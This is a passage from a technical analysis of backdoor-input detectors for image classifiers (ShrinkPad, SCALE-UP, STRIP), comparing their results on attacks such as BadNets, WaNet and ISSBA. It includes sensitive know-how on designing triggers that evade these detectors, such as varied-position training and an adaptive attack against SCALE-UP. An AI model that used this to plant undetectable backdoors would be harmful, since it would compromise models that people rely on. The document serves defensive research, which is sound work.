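Changes that left the trigger in place were much less useful. On ResNet-34, random noise strong enough to cut clean accuracy to 36.4% still left the BadNets trigger working every time. Random changes of up to 40% in brightness, contrast, saturation or hue also left BadNets' success rate at 100%, and the Label-Consistent attack's rate never fell below 92.6%. Darkening only the trigger had made it less effective in the earlier experiment, but these brightness changes applied to the whole image and, as Li and colleagues suggest, probably altered the trigger too little to matter.

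### From cleaning to detection

Li and colleagues published ShrinkPad as a way to clean inputs, not to flag them. Recent work still mostly treats it this way. For example, *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) and *SemPurify* (2026) use it as a baseline for their own cleaning methods.

The attack success rate does not measure how many triggered images get their correct label back after cleaning. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) reports both figures for ten attacks on CIFAR-10. After ShrinkPad, an average of 39.0% of triggered images still received the target label and 36.0% received their correct label, which leaves about a quarter with some other wrong label. That share was largest for SIG, an attack that overlays regular stripes on the image. ShrinkPad reduced SIG's success rate to 0.1%, but only 36.1% of the triggered images received their correct label.

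A wrong label that differs from the target is a failure for cleaning but not for detection, since a detector only needs the prediction to change. If C(x) is the label for image x and T(x) is the shrunk and padded version, the rule is to flag x if

C(T(x)) ≠ C(x)

Using ShrinkPad for detection takes one more query than using it for cleaning, because the model must also classify the original image. The test usually does not flag triggered images on which the attack failed, since their label was right before the alteration and usually stays right. Because most of the image remains recognisable after the alteration, the test does not require a trigger that works regardless of the image's content. Guo and colleagues found that ShrinkPad detected source-specific backdoors, on which STRIP fails, about as well as ordinary ones.

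With a single random position, the result is a yes or a no, and the defender has no threshold to adjust. Repeating the draw gives a graded score. The defender shrinks and pads the image K times, each time at a new random position, and computes

s(x) = (number of altered copies whose label differs from C(x)) / K

Suppose a trigger still works in four of the nine positions that a two-pixel shrinkage allows. A single draw misses it 44% of the time. If the defender makes ten draws and flags images whose label changes in at least three of them, the miss rate falls to 2.5%. Whether this also reduces false alarms on clean images depends on how stable their labels are. An image that loses its label in 5% of draws has a 5% chance of a false alarm with one draw and about 1% with ten. For an image closer to the boundary between two classes, which loses its label in 20% of draws, the chance rises from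 20% to 32%.

Since there are only nine or 25 positions, a defender can also try all of them. This removes randomness from the score but requires more queries.

Lite-BD, a defence by Miah and Bi, compares the model's label for an image before and after altering the image. It first shrinks the image and enlarges it again with a network that restores fine detail. If the label changes, Lite-BD treats the image as triggered and returns the restored version. If the label stays the same, it filters out one band of the image's spatial frequencies after another and checks the label each time. It accepts the original image as clean only if the label never changes.

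### Clean images that lose their label

Li and colleagues did not measure how often shrinking changes a clean image's label, but their accuracy figures give bounds on this false alarm rate. On ResNet-34 with the BadNets backdoor, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.1% to 91.4% after shrinking, so at least 2.7% of them must have changed label. At most 14.5% can have changed, because at least one of two differing labels must be wrong, and the network mislabelled 5.9% of the images before shrinking and 8.6% after. For VGG-19, the same reasoning gives a false alarm rate between 4.3% and 20.5%.

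Those networks were probably a favourable case, because they had been trained on padded and shifted images, which can show an object slightly off centre beside a black edge. Guo and colleagues trained most of their backdoored networks without such augmentation.

Miah and Bi found much larger losses. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad reduced average clean accuracy from 93.3% to 69.6%, so at least 23.7% of clean images changed label. On the road signs of GTSRB, accuracy under the BadNets attack fell from 94.7% to 9.1%, so a detector based on label changes would have raised a false alarm for at least 85.6% of clean signs. Miah and Bi blame the padding. They also compared ten alterations using 100 images and five attacks. Shrinking the image and enlarging it back to full size, which leaves no black edge, reduced attack success the most on average.

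The two sets of results differ too much to predict ShrinkPad's false alarm rate on a new network. A defender can measure the rate by running clean images through the network before and after shrinking and padding them. But this loses one advantage of the original method, which needed no clean images.

### How comparisons have scored ShrinkPad

Most of what is known about ShrinkPad as a detector comes from the comparison by Guo and colleagues, who report an AUROC for each attack. To calculate an AUROC, they must have given each input a suspicion score. They say that they implemented ShrinkPad with the official code in BackdoorBox and that the method uses the model's predictions on altered inputs, but they do not specify the score or the number of random draws.

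In the BackdoorBox documentation, Li, Ya and colleagues classify ShrinkPad as a pre-processing defence, separate from methods that diagnose individual samples. Their example code alters the images, predicts their labels and computes the attack success rate over a whole dataset, without scoring individual inputs. The toolbox's project page, *BackdoorBox* by THUYimingLi, likewise lists ShrinkPad under sample pre-processing and SCALE-UP under input-level detection. The instructions that Guo and colleagues published with their code include steps for computing SCALE-UP scores but not ShrinkPad scores.

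A comparison of labels after one draw would be consistent with at least one of the published values. For a score that is either 0 or 1, the AUROC is

(1 + detection rate − false alarm rate) / 2

In the ResNet-34 test by Li and colleagues, every BadNets attack succeeded before the alteration and 1.5% succeeded afterwards, so the detection rate would have been 98.5%. With a false alarm rate between 2.7% and 14.5%, the AUROC would lie between 0.92 and 0.98. Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.951 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, which falls within that range, but their networks were different and a graded score could give the same value, so the match does not show which scoring method they used. The method matters when a trigger survives in some positions and fails in others, because many draws can separate inputs that a single draw confuses. A low published AUROC may therefore partly reflect the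 scoring.

### Large and image-wide triggers

ShrinkPad can move a trigger by only a few pixels, so a large patch still overlaps much of its original position. If a 3 × 3 patch moves two pixels up and two to the left, it covers only one of the nine pixels it occupied in training. A 6 × 6 patch moved by the same amount still covers 16 of its 36. This may explain why ShrinkPad reduced the success rate of BadNets only to 49.5% in the tests of Miah and Bi, who used a 6 × 6 trigger on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ShrinkPad failed against fairly large triggers.

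ShrinkPad can work even against triggers that cover the whole image, so trigger size alone does not determine the outcome. Li and colleagues tested a universal adversarial perturbation, a faint, noise-like trigger similar to the one in TUAP. ShrinkPad-4 reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 12.4% on VGG-19 and to 6.2% on ResNet-34. These rates are higher than those for the small square, but Neural Cleanse did not reduce the attack's success rate at all. In Miah and Bi's tests, ShrinkPad nearly eliminated the SIG attack, whose striped trigger also covers the whole image.

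Other triggers still worked in the same tests. LF, whose trigger is a smooth, low-frequency pattern, succeeded 96.8% of the time on CIFAR-10. WaNet, which bends the image slightly, succeeded 59.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes.

The likely reason is how quickly a pattern changes from one pixel to the next. Moving a fine pattern by two pixels puts dark parts where light ones were, so almost every pixel value differs from the training version. A smooth pattern or a gentle warp changes little over two pixels, so the network still recognises it. In the cleaning tests in *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), ShrinkPad matched or slightly beat the paper's own method in a few cases, including several tests of an attack called FTrojan. The paper suggests that simple alterations can be effective when a trigger is highly sensitive to resizing.

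### Triggers learned in varied positions

ShrinkPad relies on the network having learned the trigger in one place and at one size. Li and colleagues also tested networks trained with the trigger at varied positions and sizes. The BadNets trigger then worked on 100% of images, with or without ShrinkPad, on both VGG-19 and ResNet-34. After ShrinkPad-4, the Blended attack succeeded at least 98.7% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary version. The Label-Consistent attack succeeded 90.9% of the time on VGG-19 and 98.7% on ResNet-34. A detector that compares the labels before and after ShrinkPad would let nearly all of these inputs through, because the network would give the target label both times.

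In this experiment, a network that saw black edges mainly on poisoned images could learn to treat the edges as a trigger, and ShrinkPad's black padding would then add that trigger to every input. To rule this out, the researchers put black edges on clean training images too.

They also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, to see what the networks were responding to. With the ordinary backdoor, the map of a triggered image was concentrated on the trigger, but after ShrinkPad it followed the outline of the object. With the backdoor trained on varied trigger positions, the map stayed on the trigger even after ShrinkPad. They also used 100 images to compare the most influential paths through the network with the ordinary backdoor. Consistent with the maps, triggered images took much the same paths as clean ones after ShrinkPad.

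The defender can respond by shrinking the image further. When Li and colleagues shrank images by more than the variation the network had learned, the attack success rate fell sharply again. But the defender does not know how much variation that was, and every extra pixel of shrinkage removes more detail from clean images. Increasing the variation also lowered the success rate of the Label-Consistent attack, even without a defence. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of poisoned images, since a network needs more examples to learn a trigger that varies more.

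### Triggers seen by a camera

The distance and angle of a camera affect the position and size of a sticker in a photograph, much as ShrinkPad changes the position and size of a trigger in an input image. A static trigger that fails after ShrinkPad should therefore also tend to fail when it is a sticker photographed on a real object.

Li and colleagues tested this by printing CIFAR-10 images with the BadNets trigger and photographing them from near and far. The network with the ordinary backdoor classified all the photographs correctly. The network that had learned the trigger in varied positions labelled them all "deer", the attack's target label, and did the same with photographs of objects unlike anything in CIFAR-10. The test shows that such an attack is possible, but the researchers show too few photographs to estimate its success rate reliably.

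An ordinary BadNets backdoor did respond to a real sticky note on a stop sign that Gu and colleagues photographed, but their network had learned from street scenes, in which signs appear at many sizes and in many places. The trigger on those signs probably varied in size and position too, without any special effort by the attacker.

Li, Ya and colleagues included the attack with varied triggers in BackdoorBox as PhysicalBA, a name that later comparisons also use. Their example varies the trigger's angle and colour as well as its position and size, so networks called PhysicalBA in different papers may have been trained on different amounts of variation. Triggers made for real objects have to tolerate displacement when a camera captures them, so ShrinkPad is least reliable against them. The same tolerance helps STRIP, because a trigger that works at many sizes and angles is also more likely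 to work when the input is blended with another image.

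## SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP brightens pixels without moving them, so it does not depend on the trigger having a fixed position. The idea came from the experiment in which Li and colleagues found that the BadNets square worked just as well when it was brighter. A defender cannot brighten only the trigger without knowing where it is, so Guo and colleagues brightened the whole image.

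### Brightening the whole image

Guo and colleagues first compared ResNet-34 networks with and without a backdoor on CIFAR-10, using two attacks, BadNets and ISSBA, which each had a success rate of at least 99%. They multiplied all the pixel values of an image by larger and larger factors and recorded the probability the network still assigned to the label it had predicted for the original image.

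In the network without a backdoor, this probability fell for both clean and triggered images. In the backdoored networks, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. Guo and colleagues named the effect scaled prediction consistency. They later found it in VGG-19 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

Triggered images did not keep their label in the control network, which had no backdoor. Their stability in the backdoored network therefore can't be merely the effect of a bright patch dominating the picture, and must come from something that network learned from the poisoned images.

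Guo and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that a network responds more linearly to a trigger than to ordinary features. If the response to the trigger were a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, tripling the pixel values would triple the ax term. The response to fur or a wheel depends on combinations of edges and textures, which may not grow in proportion to the pixel values. This is an intuition, and it stops applying to any pixel that has reached its maximum brightness.

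### Counting the labels that hold

Some rented classifiers return only a label, so SCALE-UP counts labels instead of averaging probabilities. The defender chooses a set S of factors, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and multiplies the image x by each one. Clipping then cuts any pixel value above 1 back to 1. With C(x) again as the predicted label, the scaled prediction consistency (SPC) of the image is

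SPC(x) = (number of factors n in S for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / (number of factors in S)

The defender flags x if SPC(x) is greater than a threshold T. With five factors, this takes six queries, one for the original and five for the brightened copies.

Suppose a network labels a clean photograph "cat". It still predicts "cat" at factors 3 and 5, but predicts "frog" at 7 and 9 and "aeroplane" at 11. The prediction matches the original label for two of the five copies, so the SPC is 0.4. Suppose the same photograph carries a trigger with the target label "ship". The network predicts "ship" for the original and the first four copies, and "aeroplane" for the last, so the SPC is 0.8. With T = 0.5, the detector flags only the triggered photograph.

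The defender compares the network's prediction for each copy with its prediction for the original image, and so does not need the true label. If the trigger fails to work on the original image, the network predicts "cat" as usual, and the SPC will probably be similar to that of a clean image.

In their rebuttal to the paper's reviewers, Guo and colleagues accept that catching every triggered image may bring some false alarms, and note that users can adjust the threshold T to suit their needs. The adjustment is coarse, however, because with five factors the only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which leaves five useful settings. If 8% of clean images kept their label in all five copies, the strictest useful setting would flag all of them and anything stricter would flag nothing, so a defender could not choose a false alarm rate of 1%.

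Additional factors would give a finer scale. On Tiny ImageNet, Guo and colleagues found that detection improved as they increased n, and that n ≥ 11 was enough for the best results in most settings. TUAP was the attack most sensitive to n. They describe n here as the number of factors but use it elsewhere in the paper for the factor itself, so 11 could be the number of copies or the largest factor.

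### What clipping does to a picture

Multiplying every pixel value by n would preserve the pixels' relative brightness if the results weren't clipped. Clipping changes the relative brightness because every value of 1/n or more becomes 1.

| Factor | Values that become 1 | 0.05 becomes | 0.1 becomes | 0.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 and above | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 and above | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
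| 7 | 0.143 and above | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.111 and above | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.091 and above | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

In a greyscale picture, all pixels above a third of the maximum value become white at a factor of 3, and all but the darkest become white at a factor of 11. Neighbouring greys of 0.4 and 0.6 both become 1 at a factor of 3, so the edge between them disappears. In dark areas, multiplication can instead make an almost invisible detail stand out, as when values of 0.02 and 0.08 become 0.22 and 0.88 at a factor of 11.

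In a colour picture, clipping acts separately on red, green and blue. Multiplying a brown pixel with values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 by 3 gives 1, 0.9 and 0.15, a strong yellow. Multiplying it by 11 gives 1, 1 and 0.55, a pale yellow.

Multiplying and clipping the pixel values doesn't change pure black or white pixels, because zero times any factor is still zero and clipping returns white to 1. If a trigger consists of both, its pattern stays visible while the content around it turns white, which is the ideal case for SCALE-UP.

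A plain white patch is less favourable to SCALE-UP. The BadNets example in BackdoorBox, the toolbox of Li and colleagues, uses a 3 × 3 white square. The square stays white when its pixel values are multiplied, but at a factor of 3 any neighbouring pixel with at least a third of the maximum value also turns white, and the square merges into its background.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, identify this as one of two ways clipping makes SCALE-UP fail. The other is that clean images with many black and white pixels barely change when multiplied, so they keep their label and cause false alarms. Hou and colleagues have a reason to stress these failures, since they propose a rival detector that scales the network's weights instead. But their paper shares an author with SCALE-UP, and the arithmetic supports both points.

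Multiplying the pixel values can make a faint trigger vanish or grow stronger, depending on the background. The Blended example in BackdoorBox uses a white square at 20% opacity, so over a background of brightness x, its pixels have the value 0.8x + 0.2. On a mid-grey background of 0.5, the trigger pixels are 0.6, and a factor of 3 turns both the trigger and the background white. On a black background, the trigger pixels are 0.2, which becomes 0.6 at a factor of 3 and 1 at a factor of 5, where the trigger is an opaque white square on black.

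This arithmetic does not fully explain the first results of Guo and colleagues. Their BadNets trigger was a 4 × 4 square of random pixel values. If the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying by 3 would turn two thirds of them into 1, and multiplying by 11 would turn 91% into 1. The trigger was becoming a nearly uniform white patch, but the network's confidence in the target label stayed fairly stable.

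ISSBA is even harder to explain. Its invisible pattern changes pixel values only slightly, so clipping should erase it in the bright parts of the image and leave it only in the dark ones.

A backdoored network may assign many overexposed images to the target label, whether or not they contain a trigger. Clean images would then lose their original label while triggered images kept theirs, so SCALE-UP would work even if brightening destroyed the trigger. Guo and colleagues report how confidence in the original label changed, but not which labels replaced it, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. They do cite earlier work in which ISSBA and WaNet made CIFAR-10 networks unusually sensitive to noisy or unfamiliar images. If the explanation is right, clean images that belong to the target class should also keep their label when brightened, and the detector would tend to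 flag them by mistake.

### Correcting for naturally stable classes

Guo and colleagues found that when pixel values are multiplied, clean images from some classes keep their predicted label more often than those from others. A single threshold for all classes therefore produces most of its false alarms in these more stable classes. The version of SCALE-UP that uses clean images corrects for this.

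The defender computes the SPC of each of these images, then the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each class. The defender then adjusts the SPC of each new image using the μ and σ of its predicted class. On Tiny ImageNet, performance improved as the number of clean images per class increased to about 100, the number used in the main tests. That amounts to 1,000 images for ten classes, but 20,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

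The usual way to make such an adjustment is to measure how many standard deviations a score lies above its class mean:

(SPC(x) − μ) / σ

The formula printed in the paper is different:

SPC(x) − μ / σ

Here the division applies only to the mean. To illustrate why the difference matters, we can compare the scores that an image with an SPC of 0.8 would get in three invented classes.

| Predicted class | Mean μ | Deviation σ | (SPC − μ) / σ | SPC − μ / σ |
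|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Frog | 0.2 | 0.05 | 12 | −3.2 |

With the usual formula, an SPC of 0.8 is ordinary for an aeroplane, high for a cat and extreme for a frog, since clean frogs almost always score near 0.2. The printed formula gives the frog the same score as the aeroplane. It lowers the scores of a class whose clean images have very similar SPCs, even if scaling usually changes their predicted label. SPC only ranges from 0 to 1, while μ/σ ranges from 1 to 4 in this example, so the final score depends more on the predicted class than on the image's SPC.

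The printed formula may contain a misplaced bracket. The formula for σ just above it certainly contains an error, because it subtracts the class mean from the image x instead of from SPC(x). But Guo and colleagues also say, without explaining how, that they automatically balance the two terms to bring them to the same level, which makes more sense for a difference of two separate terms. They have published their code with saved SPC values for several attacks. Anyone who wants to reuse the correction should check which formula the code implements before relying on a threshold.

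Even the usual formula has a potential weakness. Every successful attack produces the target label, so the defender adjusts the scores of all these inputs by the statistics of that one class. If clean images of the target class are very stable, with a mean SPC of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a triggered image with a perfect SPC of 1 would score only 0.67 after the adjustment. A clean image labelled "cat" with an SPC of 0.6 could score 2 under the statistics of its own class and look more suspicious.

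The correction made little difference in the main tests, raising the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.933. Even this small gain may not come from the correction, because the two averages may come from networks trained differently. For the version with clean samples, Guo and colleagues also poisoned some images with labels other than the target, so that the backdoored networks would react to noisy images much as networks without a backdoor do.

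### Theorem 1

Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified model. They treat the network as kernel regression, which predicts a label by a weighted vote of the training images. For an input z, the weight of the training image x_i is

K(z, x_i) = exp(−2γ‖z − x_i‖²)

Here ‖z − x_i‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, and γ is a positive constant. Training images similar to the input therefore get far more weight than distant ones. If P is the total weight of the poisoned training images and B is the total weight of the clean ones, the target label receives at least P / (P + B) of the vote.

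Let x' be a triggered image given by the mask formula with trigger pattern t. According to Theorem 1, the model assigns the target label to n·x' for every n ≥ 1 as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones.

The proof compares each poisoned training image with the clean image that the attacker started from. For an opaque patch, the two are identical outside the patch, so which one is closer to the input depends only on the trigger pixels. At n = 1, the input has the same trigger pixels as the poisoned image, so the poisoned image is closer and gets the greater weight. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, P is greater than B, and the target label gets more than half the vote.

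At larger factors, a trigger pixel of the input has the value nt. Let δ = t − x_i be the difference between the trigger pixel and the clean pixel in the same place. The squared distance to the clean pixel minus the squared distance to the poisoned one is

(nt − x_i)² − (nt − t)² = δ² + 2(n − 1)δt

The poisoned image is closer if the sum of this quantity over all trigger pixels is positive. Guo and colleagues assume that δt averages out to about zero, so that the sign of the sum depends on δ², which is never negative.

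That assumption is harmless for black and white triggers. If t = 1, then δ cannot be negative, and the second term only strengthens the conclusion. If t = 0, the second term is zero.

The conclusion can fail for a dark grey trigger on brighter content. If t = 0.3, the clean pixel is 0.5 and the factor is 3, then δ = −0.2 and the sum is 0.04 − 0.24 = −0.20. Multiplication has raised the trigger pixel to 0.9, which is closer to the clean value of 0.5 than to the 0.3 that the network learned.

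The theorem also leaves out clipping, although the detector clips every copy. Clipping helps with a white trigger because it returns the trigger pixel to exactly the value seen in training. It does not help with the grey trigger, because at factors of 5 and above the pixel becomes 1, which is still closer to 0.5 than to 0.3.

A larger difference between the theorem and the experiments is the amount of poisoning. The theorem concerns equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, which means half the training set is poisoned, whereas Guo and colleagues poisoned 5–10% in their main experiments. At 10%, there are nine clean images for every poisoned one, so the poisoned images need nine times the average weight of the clean ones to reach half the vote. At 5%, they need 19 times. The target label could win with a smaller share if the clean images split their votes among many classes, but the theorem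 does not prove that it would. Guo and colleagues also apply their conclusion to networks that overfit the poisoned images, but the formal statement does not include this condition.

The case for SCALE-UP depends on its experimental results, because Theorem 1 gives it only limited support. The theorem does not cover WaNet and ISSBA, which do not follow the mask formula and are the attacks on which SCALE-UP most outperforms older detectors. It also implies nothing about clean images. A model could satisfy the theorem and still give each clean image the same label at every brightness level, which would make SPC useless.

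### Weak, large and multiple triggers

Guo and colleagues tested whether SCALE-UP needs a heavily poisoned training set by lowering the share of poisoned images for BadNets on CIFAR-10. At 0.4%, or 200 of the 50,000 training images, the attack success rate was below 70%. SCALE-UP's AUROC was still above 0.95 for the triggered images that received the target label, and above 0.8 for all triggered images.

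Most of the difference between the two figures is probably due to failed attacks. If 70% of triggered images succeed and have an AUROC of 0.95, while the other 30% behave like clean images and have an AUROC of 0.5, the combined value is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

Missing inputs on which the trigger has no effect does the defender little harm, so the higher figure matters more for security. It shows that SCALE-UP can work with far less poisoning than Theorem 1 requires.

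Yet Guo and colleagues warn that detection may be much worse when a backdoor has a low success rate, because the method requires a network that has overfitted its poisoned images. The BadNets test does not contradict this warning, since it covered only a small patch on one dataset. A faint or image-wide trigger that the network has barely learned could work on the original image but fail as soon as the brightness changes.

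Trigger size had little effect on detection. For BadNets and PhysicalBA on Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC stayed above 0.93 at every size tested. This is expected, because brightening does not move the trigger, and a large patch keeps as much of its pattern as a small one.

Attackers can also plant several backdoors in one network. When Guo and colleagues trained networks with several triggers for the same target label, SCALE-UP still performed well on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Using several target labels reduced its performance slightly. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes were targets of BadNets backdoors, the AUROC was still at least 0.883. They did not repeat this test on Tiny ImageNet, where earlier work had found that backdooring more than 14% of the labels noticeably reduced clean accuracy.

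SCALE-UP also did well against source-specific backdoors. Without clean samples, its AUROC was 0.971 on CIFAR-10 and 0.936 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.617 and 0.601 for STRIP. Unlike STRIP's blending, brightening an image doesn't add content from another class.

But the result is somewhat surprising, because brightening has to damage the content enough for clean images to lose their label, and a source-specific backdoor needs some of that content to stay recognisable. SCALE-UP's two values also match those for the ordinary BadNets attack to three decimal places. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the trigger worked on images from other classes, so it is hard to judge how closely the backdoor depended on its source class. STRIP's low scores suggest that it did to some degree.

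### Random noise in place of brightness

Any alteration that changes the model's predicted labels for clean images more often than for triggered ones could produce a score like SPC. To test whether brightness in particular matters, Guo and colleagues replaced the multiplication with random noise of increasing strength and again counted the unchanged labels.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, no clean samples | AUROC with scaling | AUROC with noise |
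|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.976 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.497 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.421 |
| Average of all six attacks | 0.928 | 0.724 |

Noise worked about as well as scaling against the two patch attacks, but it was no better than chance against WaNet and worse than chance against ISSBA, where triggered images tended to lose their label sooner than clean ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that these invisible, image-wide triggers are less robust to noise. The average on Tiny ImageNet was 0.706, and using clean samples from each class hardly improved the result on either dataset.

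The experiment suggests that scaling has a specific advantage against image-wide triggers, but Guo and colleagues could not explain why. They write that they trained the networks for their ablation study, which tests parts of the method separately, to respond to noise much as networks without backdoors do. If the noise test used these networks, that training could have affected the comparison by removing some of the differences that a noise-based detector would otherwise have found.

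A camera or file compression may add noise to an image before it reaches the detector. Guo and colleagues included slightly noisy copies of both clean and triggered images in their main tests. They also tested SCALE-UP at several noise levels on Tiny ImageNet, where it remained effective against BadNets and PhysicalBA. They used only these two attacks because the others no longer worked reliably on noisy images.

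### An attack designed against SCALE-UP

An attacker who controls the training can make a trigger work on the original image but not reliably on brightened copies. Guo and colleagues tested such an adaptive attack with a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly below chance. The backdoor still worked at normal brightness, but SCALE-UP could no longer detect it by checking whether predictions stayed the same under scaling.

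Adding random Gaussian noise with a magnitude below 0.3 greatly reduced the adaptive attack's success rate but had little effect on the ordinary BadNets backdoor. Guo and colleagues conclude that defenders can easily stop the adaptive attack this way. They suspect that the training that prevents the trigger from working at other brightness levels also makes it less tolerant of other changes, but they leave the mechanism to later work.

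This defence may substantially reduce accuracy on clean images. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would cover a large part of the range. Guo and colleagues report the noise's effect on the attacks but not its effect on clean accuracy at that strength. In the earlier experiments by Li and colleagues, noise that left a BadNets trigger fully effective made a network misclassify most clean images. Weaker noise might disrupt the adaptive attack and still let the network classify clean images correctly, but a defender would have to find the right strength for the particular network.

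The defender would also need to run two tests and interpret them in opposite ways. An image would be suspicious if it kept its label when brightened or lost it under light noise. Each test adds false alarms. The experiment does not show how well the combination would work against an attacker who anticipated both tests, since the adaptive attack was designed only against scaling.

### Simple images that stay recognisable

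SCALE-UP can also fail without any effort by the attacker, if clean images keep their predicted labels at every brightness. Guo and colleagues report that the detector may sometimes fail on simple tasks such as classifying MNIST's handwritten digits and GTSRB's road signs, though they give no figures. They explain that these datasets have little variety, so a network overfits the clean images as well as the poisoned ones. Predictions for both kinds are then stable, and SPC cannot separate them.

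For MNIST, clipping offers a more direct explanation. A digit consists mostly of white strokes on a black background, with some grey along the edges. Multiplication leaves the black and white pixels unchanged and turns the grey ones white, so the strokes become slightly thicker. Any competent network should still recognise a 7 with thicker strokes. Hou and colleagues describe this failure with black and white images, and it does not require overfitting.

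Training the network on more varied digits should make it easier to protect if overfitting is the cause, but would make it harder to protect if clipping is the cause, because the network would recognise thick digits even more reliably. Guo and colleagues have not tested the two explanations against each other.

The results for road signs are harder to explain. The images are colour photographs, so clipping changes many of their pixels, but the signs' simple shapes and few strong colours may remain recognisable in an overexposed picture. Overfitting could also contribute. STRIP, by contrast, worked well against input-agnostic triggers on both datasets.

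Training can have a similar effect on more complex pictures. Guo and colleagues mostly trained without data augmentation, but many developers vary the brightness of their training images so that a network will cope with different lighting. Such a network would presumably keep its labels for clean images over a wider range of factors, which would raise SPC for clean inputs and narrow the gap between their scores and those of triggered inputs.

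A defender with some clean images can check for all of these problems before using the detector by measuring how often the images keep their label after scaling. If most of them have an SPC near 1, no threshold will give both few false alarms and few misses. A defender who has no clean images, and so uses the version of SCALE-UP that needs none, can't run this check and would discover the problem only from the number of alarms.

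## The three detectors tested on the same attacks

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the networks, triggers and measures differ. Guo and colleagues introduced SCALE-UP and tested it, STRIP and ShrinkPad against the same six attacks.

### The shared test

The main tests used ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and a further test used VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet. For each attack, Guo and colleagues picked a target label at random, poisoned 5–10% of the training images and trained for 200 epochs. They report an attack success rate of at least 98% in the main text, but the lowest rates in an appendix are 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on Tiny ImageNet. These high rates suit STRIP and SCALE-UP, since both depend on the network having learned the trigger firmly.

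BadNets, Label-Consistent and PhysicalBA use a patch as the trigger, while TUAP, WaNet and ISSBA change the whole image. Only PhysicalBA varies the patch's position and size during training. Each detector scored the clean and triggered test images and copies of both with slight random noise. STRIP used class probabilities, while ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP used only predicted labels. The values below are AUROCs for CIFAR-10, and those for SCALE-UP are from the version that needs no clean images.

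| Attack | STRIP | ShrinkPad | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.947 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.971 | 0.631 | 0.969 |
| TUAP | 0.671 | 0.869 | 0.816 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.531 | 0.918 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.928 |

SCALE-UP has by far the best average, but its lead over STRIP comes entirely from the image-wide triggers. On the three patch attacks, STRIP averages 0.967 and SCALE-UP 0.962. An operator who worries mainly about patch attacks and has access to the model's output probabilities would gain no accuracy by switching from STRIP to SCALE-UP.

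The results on Tiny ImageNet follow the same broad pattern. The first value in each cell is for ResNet and the second for VGG-19.

| Attack | STRIP | ShrinkPad | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.959 / 0.941 | 0.871 / 0.857 | 0.936 / 0.936 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.939 / 0.908 | 0.938 / 0.919 | 0.904 / 0.846 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.959 / 0.941 | 0.672 / 0.631 | 0.939 / 0.907 |
| TUAP | 0.638 / 0.576 | 0.866 / 0.831 | 0.763 / 0.858 |
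| WaNet | 0.501 / 0.521 | 0.498 / 0.499 | 0.943 / 0.893 |
| ISSBA | 0.471 / 0.489 | 0.492 / 0.490 | 0.948 / 0.767 |
| Average | 0.745 / 0.729 | 0.723 / 0.705 | 0.905 / 0.868 |

(Guo and colleagues print 0.737 as ShrinkPad's average with ResNet, but their six values average 0.723.)

SCALE-UP's result on ISSBA changed the most between the two networks, falling from 0.948 with ResNet to 0.767 with VGG-19. Using clean images to correct for stable classes raised the VGG-19 value to 0.836. So SCALE-UP's strong result against invisible, image-specific triggers depends partly on the type of network. On VGG-19, STRIP beat SCALE-UP on all three patch attacks.

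The Tiny ImageNet classifiers were also weak. Guo and colleagues report that the backdoored networks had a clean accuracy of at least 37.0%, compared with at least 90.0% on CIFAR-10. If a network is often wrong, its predictions probably change easily when the input is perturbed, which would give ShrinkPad more false alarms. That may explain part of ShrinkPad's fall on BadNets from 0.951 to 0.871, although its value for Label-Consistent hardly changed.

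### Patches

All three detectors catch BadNets because its trigger, a small opaque patch, is strong and tied to one position. Label-Consistent poisons the training set with correctly labelled images, but its trigger at run time is also a fixed patch. The three detectors score within 0.02 of one another on this attack on CIFAR-10.

PhysicalBA evades ShrinkPad but not STRIP or SCALE-UP. The attack trains the network to recognise the trigger patch after it has been shifted or resized, so ShrinkPad's changes to the image don't disable it. This training also makes the trigger more stable in general, and STRIP and SCALE-UP detect triggers by their stability.

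ShrinkPad's 0.631 is still better than chance. If its score came from comparing labels after a single draw, the AUROC formula for a yes-or-no score would mean that it flagged triggered images 26 percentage points more often than clean ones:

2 × 0.631 − 1 = 0.262

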